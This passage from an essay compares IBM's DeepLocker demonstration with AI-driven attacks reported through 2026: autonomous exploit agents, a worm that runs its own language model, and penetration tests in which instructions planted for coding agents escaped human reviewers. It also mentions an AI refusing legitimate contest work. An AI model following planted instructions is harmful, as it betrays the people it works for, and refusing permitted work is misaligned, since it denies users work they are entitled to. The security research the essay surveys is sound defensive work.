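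OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had reported a similar pattern the month before. The groups OpenAI banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than designing new ones around it. One of them, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia, wanted to work faster and make fewer mistakes. This is close to what Kolochenko said in 2018.

His claim that AI was far from outperforming a criminal hacker now looks less accurate. In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that has no fix yet. This one bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, although an attacker still needed a valid password. Google was highly confident that AI was involved because of the code's style, which included an invented severity score. The flaw was a mistaken assumption in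 the program's logic, which conventional scanning tools tend to miss. Criminals had planned to use the exploit on a mass scale, and Google thinks it may have stopped them by discovering the exploit.

In September 2026 Google described a criminal who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents stole thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. ITPro noted that this speed and scale were usually associated with larger, better-resourced groups. Townsend (2026) made the same point in the headline *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*. The IBM team had also expected the powers of states to spread to ordinary attackers, but they had been thinking of precision like Stuxnet's, whereas the agents in this case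 gave a criminal greater reach.

Two months later, the company announced in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (Google, 2026) that its analysts had found an exposed server running a system named exploit_agent. The system analysed newly published software updates to identify the flaws they fixed, then attacked computers that did not yet have them. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reported that no hacker had to direct each step. The server held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. Another AI framework, Cairn, was also used in intrusions against targets that included US aerospace organisations.

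Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, identified the people behind exploit_agent as Russian speakers. The report of this attack superseded a finding from earlier that year in the International AI Safety Report 2026. According to a summary in TechInformed, the safety report had found that AI was automating more parts of cyberattacks but that nobody had reported one that was fully autonomous from start to finish. The exploit_agent attack ran automatically, but people still set up the system and, judging by the pattern of targets, chose where to point it.

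Otto also reported that these tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces behind. DeepLocker's makers had made the opposite choice.

### A worm that carries its own model

The closest recent parallel to DeepLocker's self-contained design is a prototype from another laboratory. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The worm ran a freely available language model on the computers it took over, so no AI company could refuse its requests or close its account. It is therefore an AI-embedded attack in the IBM team's sense, although the researchers tested it only on an isolated virtual network and never released it.

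WannaCry, the ransomware in IBM's demonstration, spread to 150 countries by exploiting a single flaw, so one fix could stop it. The prototype worm looked for whatever weakness each machine had, such as an uninstalled update or a reused password. It reached half of the test network in about five days. It was slower than traditional worms because it needed hundreds of calls to the model for every target.

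The network favoured the worm because it had no internal barriers. The researchers describe it as a worst case and say that even basic segmentation, dividing a network into separate zones, would have limited the spread substantially. In other respects they made the worm weaker than a criminal might. It used only publicly known kinds of weakness, and it had no means of hiding, so it left consistent traces that monitoring tools could look for. The experiment shows that a small, free model can drive a spreading attack, but it doesn't show how well such a worm would work against a well-defended company or if its makers tried to conceal it.

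### Timing, form and the old defences

The team expected malware that uses AI too early. LameHug was discovered almost seven years after the Black Hat talk and nearly four years after the end of Stoecklin's window, and it was a different kind of program. Kolochenko's advice not to panic "today" remained sound for several years. Buchanan and colleagues were right that phishing would benefit early. Google found in 2025 that almost every notable AI tool on sale in criminal forums advertised help with phishing. Buchanan and colleagues were less accurate about which technology would bring the most change. General-purpose language models brought the agents, although developers now use reinforcement learning to train those models too.

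Stoecklin was also mostly wrong about the form AI attacks would take. He compared DeepLocker to a sniper and ordinary malware to "spray and pray", but the AI agents of 2026 have mainly helped attackers carry out indiscriminate attacks faster. Where AI has made targeting more precise, it has done so before the attack, as the 2018 malicious-use report expected. In one case from Google's May report, an attacker tried to use a model to identify the exact computer that a high-value target used. Stoecklin's broader prediction of autonomy, scale and speed was much better than the one DeepLocker was built to demonstrate. The 2018 Reuters story also mentioned a simpler program by another researcher, Kevin Hodges, which tried several kinds of attack one after another. Hodges called it "entry-level", but it resembled later AI attacks more closely than DeepLocker did.

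Whether old defences have been enough depends on how quickly people apply them. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said in November 2026 that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", but much faster and on a much larger scale. That supports Kolochenko's view that AI would bring few new techniques. Ruben Boonen, an IBM colleague of the DeepLocker team who develops attack tools for the company's security testers, had similarly said that "we should not be too worried" for the time being, in an undated article by Kosinski that urged companies to concentrate on security fundamentals.

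Industry figures suggest that defenders have less time than they used to. TechInformed reported that IBM's 2026 threat index recorded a 44 percent rise in one year in attacks that exploited publicly reachable applications. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found that the time one criminal group takes to pass access to a victim's systems to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Neither figure isolates the effect of AI, since ordinary automation and better-organised criminals could also produce such changes.

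The exploit_agent case is a more direct reason to qualify Kolochenko's confidence. Installing an update still stops an attack on the flaw it fixes, but an automated attacker can also learn from the published update where to look. Guan and colleagues found that their prototype could exploit a newly published weakness within hours, so a company that takes a week to install updates would be exposed for most of that week.

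## Should defenders build and publish attacks?

The IBM team built DeepLocker although it had never seen an attacker use anything like it. Stoecklin defended that choice in IBM's post, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attackers can already get the parts, because the AI tools and the malware techniques are both public.
2. It is only a matter of time before somebody combines them.
3. Defenders who wait for a real case will have nothing ready when it comes.
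4. Researchers should therefore build such an attack themselves, because they need to "examine the virus" to create the "vaccine".

This argument supports building DeepLocker in a laboratory. To justify presenting it at a public conference, Stoecklin also needed to show that publication helps defenders more than it helps attackers, a premise he left unstated. Vaccine makers can study a virus without distributing it, and they usually study one that is already making people ill, whereas the IBM team had to create the malware it studied.

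The claim that the parts were already public is a weaker defense of the team's talk than it seems. If combining them was obvious, the talk taught attackers little, but it can't have taught defenders much either. If the combination was new, both sides learned something, and the case for giving the talk depends on which side could make better use of it.

### What the team released

Kirat and Jang's abstract and a video of the talk are public, and the post explains the design in words and one diagram. Readers could learn from it the main idea, that a neural network's output can serve as a decryption key. But the post contains no code and doesn't mention releasing the program or its trained model, so an imitator working from it would have had to build both.

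Withholding a program also hurts defenders, because other security companies can't test their products against it. IBM was more open with defensive software. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes an open-source library, also announced at Black Hat, that helps developers protect neural networks against poisoned training data and backdoors but is not a tool for detecting malware such as DeepLocker.

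### Three objections

Attackers can learn from a demonstration, and DeepLocker showed them how to keep a payload locked until it identifies a chosen person. But no known attack has copied the design.

A demonstration can also draw attention to a threat that doesn't materialise. Security budgets are limited, and a company that made DeepLocker its priority in 2018 would have prepared for the wrong attack. According to eWEEK, IBM said it wanted to get organisations thinking about how attackers could use AI, not to promote fear. Stoecklin nevertheless warned them that many traditional defences would miss the new threats. The misplaced attention probably did little harm, since IBM's most concrete advice, to watch for applications that behave unexpectedly, also helps against ordinary malware.

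Finally, IBM sells security products, and a vendor can profit from an alarming demonstration even if the attack never comes. It also has little reason to publicise how an analyst might defeat the attack. This doesn't make IBM's warnings false, but a recent article on its website also mixes warning with marketing. In it, Mark Hughes, who leads IBM's cybersecurity services, says the average time attackers take to exploit a published flaw fell from 23 days to nine hours within a year. The article gives no method for the figures and goes on to describe IBM's automated security platform.

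### When publication favours defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines the premise that Stoecklin left out. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages from February 2019 because it feared misuse. Other researchers then published similar models. A University of Washington team built one of them, Grover, specifically to generate fake news. The team defended its release much as Stoecklin defended DeepLocker, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that knowing the attack helps people prepare.

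Shevlane and Dafoe traced this reasoning to computer security, where researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw, allow time for a fix, and then publish. They argued that this practice works there for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. A software maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding such flaws themselves, so secrecy does little to stop them.

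They contrasted this with a case from 2003, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace all the locks in each building with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

DeepLocker is more like the locks because it doesn't exploit a flaw that somebody could repair. Computers are supposed to run applications that contain neural networks and encrypted data. Each organisation would have to set up its own behavioural monitoring, which might detect an attack too late. Publishing a detector can also help attackers. After filtering out the fake articles their detector caught, Grover's makers found that the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

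Few attackers stood to gain from IBM's talk. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply an idea but would not have thought of it. The makers of Gauss had little to learn from IBM, and ordinary criminals had little use for malware that leaves nearly everyone unharmed. The talk therefore probably did little harm, but IBM had no fix to distribute, so defenders gained mostly a warning.

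Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse, sometimes given for a risky publication, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They ask instead what decision one would want the whole field to adopt. Stoecklin did not rely on that excuse, since he was talking about attackers and not rival researchers. But a rule letting every laboratory publish any attack built from public parts would also allow work far more dangerous than DeepLocker. A better rule would distinguish between publishing an idea, detailed results, code and a finished tool, since each helps different people. IBM's post stopped at the idea, so it helped attackers much less than a downloadable program would have.

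Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their main reason was that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. That reason applies only weakly to DeepLocker because it attacks computers.

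### From a hypothetical attack to repairable faults

Kirat and Jang have since co-written papers on fixable weaknesses. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that even defensive publication can help attackers, who can learn from a public fix for one bug about a mistake that others may have repeated elsewhere. For example, one routine in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, can fail when memory is short, so any code that uses it should check for this. Developers had already added the missing check in 16 separate fixes.

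Their system, BugStone, uses one fix to search for similar bugs. A language model turns the fix into a short rule, and a conventional program finds every place in the code where the rule might apply. The model then checks each place for the bug, and people review its warnings. For the routine above, BugStone examined 197 places and flagged 10, and reviewers confirmed 4 of them.

With 135 such rules, the system checked 148,664 pieces of kernel code and flagged 22,568. Reviewers examined a random sample of 400 and found that 246 (61.5 percent) actually broke the rule. If the sample is representative, the full set contains roughly 13,900 violations, but far fewer serious security holes. Only 22 of the 246 could make the kernel use an invalid memory address. Another 80 could leak memory or other resources, 85 involved the wrong type of data, and the rest included code that was merely slow. Some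 violations were harmless because another part of the program handled the failure.

BugStone had done much better on a test set of known bugs, where 92.2 percent of its warnings were right. Half of the examples in that set were faulty, which raises any detector's share of correct warnings. BugStone caught about 86 percent of the faulty examples, and the figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the repaired ones. With the same error rates, if only one piece of code in ten were faulty, about 57 percent of its warnings would be right, close to what the reviewers found in the kernel.

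These faults have maintainers who can fix them, so the case for looking for them is much stronger than the case for DeepLocker was. But there are so many that Wu and colleagues worried reporting them all would overwhelm the kernel's maintainers, so they ranked the findings by likely harm and began building a tool to recheck them. They published the method before finishing this work, and an attacker could use the same approach on the faults that remain.

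A second paper, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026), measured how well AI can attack, using targets that nobody depends on. It studied a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university, in which teams solved security puzzles to recover hidden pieces of text. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study. The organisers wrote 17 new puzzles, so neither people nor models could have seen the answers beforehand.

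The researchers paired four AI agents with three Claude models and gave each pair up to three attempts at every puzzle. The best pair solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model fees. With the weakest model, the same agent scored 1,100. Its developers then returned to the five unsolved puzzles with a person watching and giving occasional hints. They solved two more, raising the score to 5,700, which would have won the contest.

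Second place is less impressive than it sounds, because 34 of the 41 participants in the study were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest. The winning total also came from a second round, after the developers knew which puzzles the agent had failed to solve. Even so, the experiment had a known task, a score and human opponents, which gave defenders a comparison that DeepLocker's demonstration lacked. It also showed a drawback of safeguards, as several participants found the AI's refusals the most frustrating part of using it, although everything they were doing was legitimate.

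The third paper, *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026), describes two penetration tests from 2025, in which security specialists tried, with permission, to break into agent systems. One system was an assistant that diagnosed and repaired reported bugs, and the other let customers build their own agents. In both, the testers ran their own commands on the computers that hosted the agents. Both systems were proprietary, and the testers had thought stricter development and review might have made them safer than open-source agents.

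The weaknesses were familiar, such as excessive permissions and poor isolation. The developers of the bug-fixing assistant had assumed that anyone who asked for its help consented to whatever it did. But an attacker can plant instructions that the agent reads but a human reviewer doesn't see, so approval offers little protection. Existing monitoring also missed the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

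Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating anything an agent runs as untrusted. They advise developers to give it only the access its current task requires, restrict its network connections, and record its reasoning as well as its actions. Since few developers are experts in all this, the researchers call for ready-made protections that developers can plug in. The two tests show that a proprietary product can have these weaknesses, but not how common they are. The testers gave those responsible the technical details needed for repairs, whereas with DeepLocker there had been no such owner to warn.

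### Giving defenders a head start

By 2026 AI companies were trying to give defenders new capabilities before attackers had them. In April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. IBM joined the project and said it had used the model to harden its products and had contributed fixes to open-source software.

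Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. Progress now depended on how fast people could verify the flaws, tell the software's makers and produce fixes, rather than on how fast they could find flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by that date reported 1,596 findings to 281 open-source projects, which had fixed 97 of them, or about 6 percent. The count came only weeks after the project began, so it leaves out later fixes. It still weakens Shevlane and Dafoe's assumption that software fixes follow quickly, which they made when people found flaws more slowly.

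Anthropic promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to shift its support towards disclosing flaws, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. That August, it made a successor model available through its Claude Security product and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model. It planned a broad release but would at first limit the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

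Restricting access helps only while attackers lack something comparable. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies had signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare. Some of the signatories sell the AI they recommend for defence, so the objection about vendors applies to them too.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier, who had co-written the 1998 paper on environmental keys, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it. If he is right about the model, restricting it offers little protection, because attackers can use another one. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement while the details stay private.

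Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The company published both in July and noted that neither affected systems in use. Outsiders could check the HAWK result especially easily. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted, thought the timing was excellent because the internet was just moving to new kinds of cryptography and people needed to know which ones they could trust.

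The companies made the opposite choice in December, when the systems at risk were already in use. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat.

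The newer post-quantum standards don't share these weaknesses, but adoption is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, who know the details, don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. If they published the methods now, attackers could use them against everyone who had not yet switched. But secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside cryptographers can't check the findings, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

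Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research itself much as Stoecklin had defended DeepLocker. They cited Shafi Goldwasser, one of the cryptographers behind the proofs about undetectable backdoors, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies need to keep their methods private until most systems have switched, but by the same reasoning, other laboratories may find the weaknesses before then.
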